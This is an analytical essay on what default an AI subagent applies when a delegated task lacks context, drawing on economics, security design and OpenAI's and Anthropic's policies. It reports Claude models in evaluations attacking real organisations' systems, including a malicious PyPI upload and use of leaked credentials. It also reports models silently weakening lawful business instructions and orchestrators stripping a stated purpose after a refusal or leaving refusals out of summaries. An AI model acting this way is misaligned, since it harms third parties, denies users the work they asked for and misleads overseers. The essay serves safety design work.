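In that example the employer knows the cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) model a sender who may have nothing to disclose and whose disclosure cost is private, so the recipient can only estimate it. They find that lower costs lead to more disclosure, and that full disclosure can occur even when there is some cost, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common. So a subagent shouldn't assume that any small cost of explaining a task excuses silence. If the stakes are large and an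 explanation takes one sentence, an honest sender who knew it mattered would usually give it.

That last condition matters because senders don't always know what their audience wants to hear, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes as another reason for saying nothing. An orchestrator with Call B, the check for a known security flaw, could be in this position. Mentioning a "penetration test", an authorised attempt to break into a system, might reassure one subagent and alarm another. If the orchestrator can't predict the reaction, it may leave the phrase out even though the test is legitimate.

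### Whether recipients draw the right conclusion

Unraveling also fails if recipients are too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender revealed.

Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for people who expect to get away with it. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues found that receivers' beliefs matched their actions, so receivers appear to have misjudged what silence meant rather than merely been careless.

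Learning from feedback is especially hard for subagents. A person who plays the game many times can find out how often silence hid bad news. A subagent with a fresh context does one task, returns the result and usually never learns what came of it, so a suitable level of suspicion would have to come from its training or from instructions based on someone else's records.

Some evidence suggests that language models can do the arithmetic. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence from historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, in three instalments. With no instructions on how to revise their beliefs, the models roughly followed Bayes' rule. The larger models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with the calculated probabilities, and the smaller models' estimates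 correlated less. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about missing context. The prosecution could not hide anything, since every model had seen all the evidence by the final round. Weighing a missing statement is also harder than weighing one a witness made, because the model first has to notice that something is missing and then estimate how often it would be missing anyway.

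Cheng and colleagues also give equations for some common ways people depart from Bayes' rule. One is base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how rare something is. Their formula models this by raising the prior odds to a power below 1. With a power of one half, odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 32. Where tasks routinely come with context, a subagent with this bias would put the chance of harm at about 61% when the correct figure is 4.8%. It would refuse many honest requests while believing it had reasoned carefully.

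### Orchestrators as senders

An orchestrator is like Grossman's seller because it usually knows more than the subagent and decides what to pass on. Its silence is as revealing as the seller's only if the same premises hold.

An orchestrator may well not know a task's origin or purpose. It normally has the user's words, but people often don't state a purpose, and the orchestrator rarely knows who the user is. In a harness that allows several layers of subagents, an orchestrator in the middle may have received its own task without an origin or purpose, so it would have nothing to pass on. It could say so, but the subagent below it couldn't check.

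Proving a claim is even harder for an orchestrator than for Grossman's seller, who can guarantee the weight of a diamond, because an orchestrator can usually only state what a task is for. Grossman remarks that buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A subagent that applied the same rule would treat "this is for an authorised security test" as missing context unless it could look up the authorisation. That is reasonable for a dangerous task, though it means that an honest orchestrator's explanation makes no difference when the subagent can't verify it.

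The downside of explaining a task varies more between jobs than economists' simplest models allow. A sentence about the session-timeout work would have almost no downside, while a full explanation from the hospital could expose a patient's diagnosis. A developer who passes on only the minimum may leave out both, and the subagent will see the same gap in both cases.

The premise about motive fits worst. Grossman's seller leaves the number off the box because a low number would reduce the price. When Claude Code's orchestrator asked for research on session timeouts and left out "then fix it", it had nothing to gain by hiding the repair, since the subagent would have done the same research either way. Smith points out that a manager who doesn't care about the share price affects the market's reasoning in the same way as a manager with no information. An orchestrator that writes a prompt only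 to get the work done is like the manager who doesn't care about the share price, so its silence doesn't suggest that it is hiding something.

An orchestrator can acquire a motive to remove context, however. Suppose a subagent refuses a task because of its stated purpose, and the orchestrator deletes the purpose and sends the task to a second subagent. It may do this without being told to, simply to finish the job. The second subagent sees an ordinary call with missing context. The harness handled both versions and could compare them. A purpose that disappears right after a refusal is much stronger evidence of removal than missing context alone.

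A person with a bad motive can also work through an orchestrator that has none. If that person asks for a harmful project in harmless-looking parts and never mentions the purpose, the orchestrator can pass on everything it received without revealing that purpose. The subagent would be right to infer that nobody removed context, but the call would still be harmful. This is a good reason to base the odds formula on how often harmful calls lack context, whatever the cause, rather than on how often somebody deleted it.

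The argument so far is based on how the software works. A company that runs agents could get better evidence by sampling perhaps 1,000 calls from its own records and counting how many reached the subagent with neither an origin nor a purpose. Nearly all the sampled calls will be benign, so the overall share lacking context will be close to the benign share. This limits the ratio of the malicious share to the benign share, since the malicious share can't exceed 100%. If 950 of the 1,000 calls lack context, the ratio can't be much above 1.05, and missing context is practically neutral for that harness. If only 10 lack it, the ratio could be anywhere up to about 100, and the company would then need to find out how often malicious calls lack context.

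The count would not stay valid forever, because the developer partly controls the remaining premise, that recipients assume the worst. Subagents mostly do what orchestrators ask without requiring a reason, so orchestrators have had little cause to give one. If subagents became suspicious of missing context, honest orchestrators would start adding explanations, and missing context would become rarer and more informative. But attackers could add explanations just as easily, so where the sender writes the context, suspicion would tend to produce forged explanations, and missing context would become uninformative again. An attacker can't forge the context if the harness fills it in and the sender can't change it, as with a browser and its Origin header.

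## Applying the strictest public-deployment standard

Missing context may prove little, but a subagent still has to assume something about who it is serving. One cautious option is the strictest public standard, which treats the requester as a stranger for whom the model should do nothing it wouldn't do for anyone. Under a looser standard, a pharmacist might get extra latitude for questions about lethal doses, a company's security staff for attacks on their own servers, and a researcher for studying a model without its usual safeguards.

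A subagent applying this standard still provides everything an anonymous person could get from a public chatbot, including working code, translations and explanations of diseases. It withholds only what that person couldn't get, whereas a subagent that refused every task with missing context would also refuse harmless ones, such as translating a menu.

The argument for the standard has three premises and a conclusion:

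1. The subagent's output might reach anyone.
2. Extra latitude has to come from someone entitled to grant it.
3. No grant has reached the subagent.
4. So no extra latitude applies.

### Where the argument holds

The output might reach anyone, but that is a weak reason for applying the strictest standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model serving an outside application can't know how its messages relate to what an end user sees. A subagent knows a little more, because its output normally goes to the orchestrator, which summarises it, combines it with other results or discards it. Dangerous material could survive those steps, so the possibility gives some reason for caution with a question about weapons, but very little with a column of dates. It is also irrelevant to actions such as deleting a file, whose effects don't depend on who reads the subagent's report.

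The premise about entitlement is stronger. A subagent can't grant its own requester a pharmacist's privileges. In OpenAI's ranking of instructions, that power lies mostly with developers and with OpenAI, whose system-level rules may vary with a user's age. However, context alone can override OpenAI's guidelines, so a subagent working with a hospital's files could reasonably write in clinical language without anyone's permission. This exception is small because guidelines mostly cover matters like tone.

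A subagent that has received no grant of extra latitude may be wrong to conclude that none applies. Suppose a hospital's developer has written in the orchestrator's instructions that every user is a verified pharmacist. A pharmacist asks about an overdose, and the orchestrator sends a new subagent the question "At what dose does this drug become toxic?" The developer's statement is a valid grant, but the harness didn't copy it to the subagent.

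The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that the subagent can't rely on extra latitude, but that may be enough. A bank clerk who has no record of a caller's power of attorney will treat the caller as an ordinary customer without concluding that the document doesn't exist. A subagent can likewise follow the public standard without inferring anything from the missing information, because the standard is a default for how to act, not an estimate of who is asking.

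Under this standard, extra latitude given to an orchestrator is lost at each handoff unless someone passes it on. The pharmacist would get full answers to questions the orchestrator handled itself but cautious ones to questions it delegated, with no obvious reason for the difference. The hospital's developer could prevent this by repeating the permission in the subagent's standing instructions.

### No single standard is the strictest

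A standard can be the "strictest" only if standards can be ranked. One standard is stricter than another if it permits fewer responses and none that the other forbids. Prohibitions fit this definition well. A subagent that doesn't know which of two prohibitions applies can obey both to be sure of complying.

Requirements to add something to a reply can conflict with the format the reply must take. Suppose a charity uses a subagent to sort incoming messages, and its software accepts only "urgent" or "routine" as a reply. One message comes from somebody who is thinking about suicide. If that person were going to read the reply, a careful response would include a helpline number and encouragement to call it. But the software can't parse a helpline number and might discard the record, in which case nobody at the charity would follow up. A subagent that tried to satisfy the rules for every possible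 reader would have to return nothing, which amounts to refusing the task.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rules. The company promises users of its own consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages developers who build on its models to provide the same access but doesn't require it, and it notes that output consumed by an application usually has to follow a precise format. So a model sometimes has to say more in a public product than it does inside a company's software.

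Unrequested caution can also do damage when the output is ordinary prose. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The gap was among the widest in human resources, where the rate was 66.7% for the two Claude models and 5.1% for the rest, and in legal work, where the rates were 70.8% and 19.9%.

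AlShikh tested requests from business users, not tasks passed between agents, so the rates may differ for subagents, but the harm probably still applies. When the experimenter challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment. But an orchestrator that pastes a subagent's clause into a contract has no particular reason to challenge it.

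A workable version of the standard would determine what the subagent withholds, while the task's format would determine what it can add. If the subagent thinks a warning is necessary, it can put the warning in a separate note to the orchestrator, or return the task with an explanation if the format has no room for a note. AlShikh similarly asks that a model either write what the user requested or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft.

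### The four calls under the public standard

Call A, the date reformatting, goes ahead, since any stranger could have it done.

The standard is most useful for Call D, the laboratory question about a pathogen, because it settles the middle group of questions that the developers' general rules left open. The subagent answers whatever the public model would answer and withholds the rest. A real hospital laboratory loses some detail, but the subagent at least has a rule it can apply without knowing who is asking.

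For Call B, the check for a known security flaw, the subagent could explain the flaw and how an owner would test for it. Whether it could run the test on the named server depends on the developer. Anthropic equips its released models with classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. It intends them to block "dual-use" cyber actions, which can help both attackers and defenders. If the public model wouldn't probe a server chosen by a stranger, the subagent shouldn't either, and the server's real owner has to run the check some other way.

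Call C, the deletion of old files, fits the standard badly. An anonymous member of the public has no right to delete anything in a company's storage folder, or even to look inside it. Taken literally, the standard would stop a subagent from doing nearly all internal work, including the research on session timeouts. It makes sense only if the subagent accepts the access the harness gave it and asks what the public model would do for an ordinary user with that access. Such a user can ask an agent to delete files, so the standard permits the deletion in principle. The main difficulty is finding out whether somebody still needs the files, and the standard doesn't help with that.

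### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already applies a similar fallback to human users. When it described its plans for estimating users' ages, it said that if it wasn't confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience" and give adults ways to prove their age. It repeated the rule when it added protections for teenagers to the Model Spec.

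On January 20, 2026, OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two aims: protecting teenagers and being able to "treat adults like adults". The European Union was to follow within weeks, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). In August, OpenAI introduced a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, for every user under 18 it could detect. This version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026).

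OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates a user's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. The estimate can change, and it can move an adult into the teenage version even if they gave a birth date when they signed up. The account stays active, but with less graphic violence, no sexual or romantic roleplay and some limits on features. The owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

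To appeal, an adult sends a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the result and age information such as a date of birth. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops making predictions about that account.

OpenAI admits that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. It also acknowledges that age verification isn't available to every account, and that a fault in the mobile apps has been showing the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it. A hypothetical example shows why the appeal matters. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system moves 90 of them and 5% of the adults to the teenage version, then 45 of the 135 accounts moved, or one in three, would belong to adults.

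The stricter version also has failures. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, from before and after the August launch. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, discussed harming herself for 15 minutes, and ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. Conversations of 30 minutes and an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also produced no alerts. Some of the other guardrails worked. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group found failures in five key areas. A fallback protects people only as well as the mode it falls back to. In these tests, ChatGPT should have alerted the parent, and withholding content could not replace that alert.

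Age prediction shows that a developer can run a restrictive default at scale without refusing service, but it resembles the subagent's situation less closely than the stated rule suggests. The help page describes moving accounts when the signals suggest that a user may be under 18, so in practice the system often responds to evidence about a person and can gather more over months, while a subagent has only one message. The age fallback is also meant for a minority of accounts, whereas the public standard would govern most benign calls in a harness where 90% of them lack context. And a misjudged adult can correct the error with a selfie, while the person behind a subagent's task may never learn that the subagent applied the public standard to them.

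### Assuming that the surroundings are real

A subagent that allows that it may be dealing with a real stranger should presumably also assume that the servers and files it touches are real, as OpenAI's 2026 rule on side effects requires. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that challenged this assumption. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during a security test.

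The models had a task and a stated purpose, which was to win a "capture the flag" exercise by breaking into a fictional target and finding a hidden piece of information. But some of their context was false. The evaluators told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had left the internet open. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of what a model does when nobody tells it anything, but better evidence of how models handle permission when they can't trust their instructions. Some context was also missing, since no prompt specified which systems were in scope.

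When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on July 30, 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

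The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

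A fresh subagent is in some ways like those copies, because it hasn't spent hours building a case for carrying on. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked the copies outright whether each result looked real, and a subagent would have to think of the question. Still, a judge with less context can do better when that context is misleading. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of actions when it read the transcript together with Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

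Recognising that a system was real often didn't stop the models. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan every time, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

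Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one, and the model took the name, and the fact that it could reach the site, as signs that the site was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran this incident with different additions to what the model saw:

| Addition | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real site |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
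| A registration record showing a years-old business | About 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence about whether the situation was real. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no such permission. It questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

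This favours the part of the public standard that requires permission from someone entitled to give it, and it suggests that being able to reach a system shouldn't count as permission. But entitlement isn't enough, because the evaluators were entitled to authorise attacks on their own targets and were still wrong about where the network ended. A subagent would be safer if it read any permission as covering only the systems it names. Anthropic tried a reminder to that effect on Mythos 5. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three turns of its own work came in between. Subagents with short tasks may do better because they will have read their instructions more recently.

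It also helps to give subagents a way to end a broken task. In one of the incidents, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, then looked for others. When Anthropic reran the episode with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault kept the command from working.

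Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, but still did poorly. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, and the program running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use.

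Always assuming a real target would hinder people who test security legitimately. Anthropic ran these evaluations without its public cyber classifiers, which is standard practice because the classifiers flag so much of the work. When it later applied them to three of the incidents, all three triggered them within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. The classifiers would have stopped the attacks on real companies, but also the exercise Anthropic had meant to run.

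## Fail-open and fail-closed defaults

Fail-open and fail-closed defaults determine only whether a subagent starts a task that arrives without context. Fail-open lets it start, and fail-closed stops it. Both are simpler than the public standard, which limits how much a subagent does for an unknown requester. The defaults apply only to missing context, so a subagent under either one can still refuse a task whose stated purpose is plainly harmful.

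### The case for fail-closed

Computer security has favoured fail-closed defaults for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that protect stored information. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it ten years earlier. Levchenko's slides for a computer security course, *CSE 127* (2017), reproduce the page in full.

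A system based on permission lets only the people on a list open a file, while a system based on exclusion lets in everyone except the people on its list. The two can give the same results in every case their designers anticipated. They differ in the cases the designers overlooked, and Saltzer and Schroeder expected any large system to have some.

Their other reason is that a mistake in a permission system tends to refuse someone who should have had access, which they called safe because people will quickly detect the mistake. A mistake in an exclusion system tends to let in someone who should have been refused, and may go unnoticed in normal use.

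In Call C, the deletion of old files, a subagent working by permission would delete the files only if it found a record that somebody with authority over the folder had approved the deletion. A subagent working by exclusion would delete them unless it found a reason to keep them. When context is missing, neither subagent finds what it is looking for, so the first keeps the files and the second deletes them.

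Saltzer and Schroeder listed a companion principle, complete mediation, under which a system checks every access for authority. They noted that this requires a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". Most agent harnesses have no such method. A subagent that failed closed in one would refuse nearly everything, because the harness keeps no record of where requests come from.

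### Whether anyone notices a refusal

The argument that mistaken refusals will be detected assumes that someone wants the access and complains when it is refused. In 1975, that someone was usually a person at a terminal. A subagent's refusal goes to its orchestrator, and whether a person hears of it depends on the harness and on what the orchestrator does next.

According to ZeroClaw's *Delegation & SubAgents*, a manual page for an agent harness, the orchestrator receives a subagent's final message marked "success: true" whenever the run finishes. The harness reports a failure only when the run can't start or breaks down. A message such as "I can't do this without knowing who asked" therefore counts as a success, and an empty reply arrives as "subagent completed without output". The orchestrator may well recognise a refusal when it reads the message, but a program that counts failures will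 miss it.

The orchestrator can then report the refusal, do the task itself, reword it for another subagent, or omit the refusal from its summary. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument holds only if the orchestrator reports the refusal. Suppose an orchestrator sends 500 supplier contracts to 500 subagents to find the ones that have expired, and 12 subagents refuse because nobody gave a reason for the task. The summary might list 31 expired contracts without mentioning that 12 contracts were never checked, and the reader would have no reason to suspect it.

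Wrongly completed tasks are also hard to notice. Someone may not look for a deleted file until months later, and a weapon-maker who gets a useful answer to Call D won't report it. So wrongful refusals are probably still easier to find, though by a smaller margin than when a person was waiting at the terminal. A harness could restore much of the original margin by giving refusals their own status and showing a person how many there were. Refusing isn't always safe, either, since refusing to repair a security flaw leaves it open.

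### A missing robots.txt

Engineers have had to choose defaults for missing information many times, and they haven't all chosen fail-closed. One of the oldest cases on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should avoid. Crawlers are the programs that search engines use to read the web. The current standard, RFC 9309, comes from Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, and it separates two ways of failing to get the file:

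- If the server answers that the file is unavailable, with a code in the 400s such as 404, the crawler may read anything on the site.
- If the server breaks down, with a code in the 500s, or the crawler can't reach it, the crawler must assume that the owner has forbidden everything.

If the breakdown lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may act as though the file didn't exist, or keep using an old copy.

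The distinction makes sense because a 404 usually means that the owner never wrote any rules, while a server error leaves open whether there are rules, and the crawler can find out by waiting. The same distinction would suit subagents. A subagent could reasonably carry on if its harness has no field for purpose, which is like a site with no robots.txt, and wait if the harness's approval records are temporarily offline, which is like a server error. But a subagent with a fresh context can't tell the two cases apart, so the harness would have to report which one applies.

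Even this standard oddly lets a crawler read every page of a site that refuses to show it the rules, because the 400s include 403, "Forbidden". That is tolerable because little depends on the file. Koster and colleagues state that the rules are not access authorization, and advise owners who need real control to use a security measure such as a login. The owner also controls whether the file is there, and is the one harmed if a crawler reads too much. In Call C, by contrast, the people who still need the files may not know about the request to delete those files.

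### Absent keys in Amazon's access rules

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers write rules that allow or deny a request depending on facts about it, such as the network address it came from. AWS calls these facts condition keys, and a request may arrive without the key that a rule checks. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the result of each kind of comparison when the key is absent. The last two columns of the table follow from those results.

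| Comparison | Result if the key is absent | Effect in a rule that allows | Effect in a rule that denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as "equals" | False | Grants nothing (fail-closed) | Blocks nothing (fail-open) |
| Negated, such as "does not equal" | True | Grants access (fail-open) | Blocks access (fail-closed) |
| Either kind with "IfExists" added | True | Grants access (fail-open) | Blocks access (fail-closed) |

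The same missing information can leave access open or closed, depending on how the rule is worded. One of AWS's examples denies a request to copy files if the field showing whether the connection is secure is "false". If the field is absent, the condition doesn't match and the rule doesn't block the request. Another example allows access only after a recent login with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. AWS notes that requests made with stored access keys carry no record of a login, so the condition fails and the rule doesn't grant access.

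A developer who writes instructions for a subagent can make the same mistake. "Delete files only if the request comes from the finance team" and "Don't delete files if the request comes from outside the finance team" can have different results when nobody has stated where the request came from, though they sound equivalent. A subagent that reads them literally will keep the files under the first wording and may delete them under the second. AWS also offers a comparison called "Null", which tests only whether a key is present. A subagent's instructions can likewise include a sentence about what to do when the origin is unknown.

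One AWS use of "IfExists" counts against requiring context everywhere. Suppose a customer wants to let a user start virtual servers of certain sizes only, and writes an ordinary comparison on the size. Starting a server also involves a disk image, security settings and other items, none of which has a server size. The comparison fails for those items, so the user can't start any server. Adding "IfExists" applies the test only where a size exists. Requiring every task to have a stated purpose would similarly block Call A, the date reformatting, even though no likely purpose would change the answer.

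The closest parallel to delegation is how AWS handles network addresses. If a customer asks one Amazon service to do something and that service calls another, the second service receives the first service's address, not the customer's. AWS cannot pass the original address along for these rules to check, and it tells customers not to use the address condition for such calls. The equivalent advice for agents would be to check a person's identity at the orchestrator, where the harness has it, unless the harness can pass it to the subagent.

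### Browsers that send no Fetch Metadata

The Referer header study measured how often one piece of provenance went missing in 2008. Browsers now send newer headers, called Fetch Metadata, with most requests over encrypted connections. One of them, Sec-Fetch-Site, shows whether a request came from the same site, from another site or directly from the user. According to MDN's *Fetch metadata*, a reference page for web developers, a web page's own code can't set or change these headers.

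A server can use Fetch Metadata headers to reject requests forged by another site, but it must first decide how to handle requests from browsers that don't send them. The sample code in Weichselbaum's Google guide, *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata*, admits such requests in its first step because not all browsers support the headers. XS-Leaks' *Resource Isolation Policy* does the same. The Go programming language's built-in web library (Go, 2025) also admits requests that have neither Sec-Fetch-Site nor the older Origin header.

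*Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Filippo's research behind Go's design, gives a better reason than compatibility. The attack works by making a victim's browser send a request, and every browser made since 2020 sends at least one of the two headers. A request with neither almost certainly came from another kind of program, which this attack can't exploit, so the missing headers are evidence that the request is safe.

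Old browsers are the exception. In *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, Edwards puts browser support at 92% for Sec-Fetch-Site and 95% for Origin, and warns that people whose browsers send neither remain exposed. Go's developers knowingly accept a similar gap. When an older browser sends only the Origin header, Go can't always tell whether the request came from an unencrypted copy of the site. In a code comment, the developers write "We fail open" and add that anyone running such a browser has already made a security trade-off.

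MDN's sample code does the opposite. It accepts only the requests it lists, so a browser that sends no Fetch Metadata gets an error. MDN gives no reason for this choice, but it may be because the sample protects an administrator's page. In the tower_sec_fetch library, *policy.rs* lets the developer decide with a setting named "reject_missing_metadata", which is off by default.

These servers can safely fail open when the headers are missing because an attacker usually can't make a current browser omit them. A subagent doesn't have that protection, since anyone who writes its task can leave out the purpose.

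The Origin header also illustrates a risk of letting a purpose field hold the word "withheld". Filippo advises servers to treat an Origin header of "null", meaning withheld, as a sign that the request came from another site. Some privacy extensions delete the header instead of setting it to "null". If the browser is too old to send Sec-Fetch-Site, the server rejects the request marked "null" but accepts the one with no Origin header. Filippo considers the deletion a security vulnerability in the extension. Similarly, if subagents questioned every "withheld" and accepted every blank, orchestrators would have a reason to leave the field blank.

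Weichselbaum's advice on introducing the policy would transfer more easily to subagents. A site should first log what the policy would reject, then fix the legitimate cases, and only then start blocking. A company could let every task go ahead for a week while logging which ones a fail-closed default would have stopped.

### Default values in agent software

Programmers who build agent harnesses make these choices too, sometimes just by leaving a field empty. In zeph_subagent, a library for starting subagents, *manager.rs* (2026) defines the information an orchestrator passes to a subagent, including a cap on how far the system should trust the subagent and a list of the tools it may use. Both fields are empty unless the caller fills them in, and an empty field means the orchestrator sets no limit.

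Treating an empty cap field as "no limit" is correct for the agent at the top, which has nobody above it. It is dangerous when a subagent starts its own subagent, because limits don't pass down automatically. According to the comments in the code, if the caller forgets to copy the cap, the new agent gets none, "which is a privilege escalation if the parent was constrained". An empty field can mean either that nobody set a limit or that somebody set one and it was lost. A required field with an explicit value for "no limit" would distinguish these cases.

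The library also keeps a running score of how risky an agent's behaviour has been. The orchestrator can pass its score down so that starting a subagent isn't "a free risk reset". If it passes nothing, the subagent starts from zero. The orchestrator's name is also optional. If present, it is included in the subagent's instructions so that the subagent can check whether a task fits the authority it expects. The name provides only a little provenance, since it goes back one step and doesn't identify a person.

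The library is permissive when the orchestrator passes down no limit, but other parts of the same file fail closed when it does. If the orchestrator passes down a list of permitted tools and the subagent's own settings list only forbidden ones, the code gives the subagent the permitted tools minus the forbidden ones. If the code doesn't recognise the kind of setting, it falls back to the orchestrator's list.

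ZeroClaw won't start a subagent with an empty prompt. It also forbids an agent from handing work to a differently configured agent unless an administrator has allowed it. But neither rule requires the task to come with context. The prompt "Check this server for the flaw" passes the first rule even though it doesn't say who owns the server.

ZeroClaw handles permissions more safely than zeph_subagent. A subagent inherits its parent's permissions automatically, and any change can only narrow them, so a forgotten setting leaves the existing limits in place. It also shares its parent's spending limit, so an agent can't get a new budget by starting subagents. Inheritance can't supply a missing purpose in the same way, because the parent may never have had one.

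A fail-closed default can also mean assuming the worst about a tool without refusing to use it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, allows each tool to carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". If a tool is unlabelled, the agent's software should assume that it can change things, may destroy data and reaches outside systems. The software then usually asks for confirmation. The standard's maintainers acknowledge that many tools still have no labels and that software varies in how strictly it applies the assumption. They also report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as a hindrance and rely more on sandboxing, which confines an agent to an enclosed environment. A cautious default can therefore have little effect if the people who run the software find it inconvenient.

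### Stripping and invention

The best argument for failing open is that most tasks without context are harmless, and in many harnesses missing context is almost no evidence of whether a task is harmful. Stopping all such tasks would halt most of the work. The main objection is that if a subagent refuses a task because of its stated purpose but accepts the same task with no purpose, anyone who expects a refusal has an incentive to delete the purpose.

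Web browsers have faced this problem for years. A site proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke, for instance after a theft. A browser can check whether a certificate is still valid, but sometimes gets no response. The security engineer Adam Langley, writing on the blog ImperialViolet (2014), calls rejecting the certificate in that case hard-fail and accepting it soft-fail. He reports that "Everyone does soft-fail". One reason is that with hard-fail, a single broken server could make many sites unreachable.

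An attacker who can intercept a visitor's traffic can often also block the check. In an earlier post on ImperialViolet (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they work 99% of the time but fail during an attack. Even successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and reduced privacy.

The comparison is fair for Call D, where the worry is that someone wants to deceive the subagent. It is less fair for Call C, because most wrongful deletions are probably accidents, in which nobody has removed the context to get a request past the subagent. A subagent that checks whether a stated purpose fits the folder will prevent some of these losses, even if it fails open when no purpose is given.

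The best argument for failing closed is that it makes the sender supply the missing information, which the sender is more likely to have than the subagent. If the sender has it, the gap only delays the task. The main objections are that failing closed blocks honest work and rewards inventing a purpose. If any plausible sentence gets a task through, an attacker will write one. An honest orchestrator that doesn't know the reason may guess, as Cursor's did when it told its subagent that someone had authorized the commits.

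A lawsuit over American medical records alleges large-scale abuse of stated purposes. Hospitals and clinics share records over national networks, where a requester states a purpose such as treatment. In January 2026, Epic, which makes medical-records software, and several healthcare providers sued Health Gorilla, a company that gives others access to the networks, and some of its clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by requesting them for treatment, then used them for other purposes. The National Law Review (2026) describes the alleged use as finding people who could join mass lawsuits.

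According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*, the complaint alleges the use of fictitious websites, shell companies and sham provider numbers, in addition to a false word in a form. It also alleges that "junk data" was added to patients' records to make it look as though treatment was taking place. Health Gorilla has asked the court to dismiss the case. It told HealthLeaders that it cooperated with investigations of some network participants and that the suit is part of a pattern in which Epic deters competitors. Motions to dismiss were still pending in March 2026.

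If the claims are right, requiring a purpose led some requesters to fabricate evidence of one, and the false evidence created a new danger for patients. The requirement may still have been worthwhile, because a stated purpose gives investigators something to compare with what the requester later did. A subagent's harness would provide that benefit only if it kept the statement and could trace it to a person.

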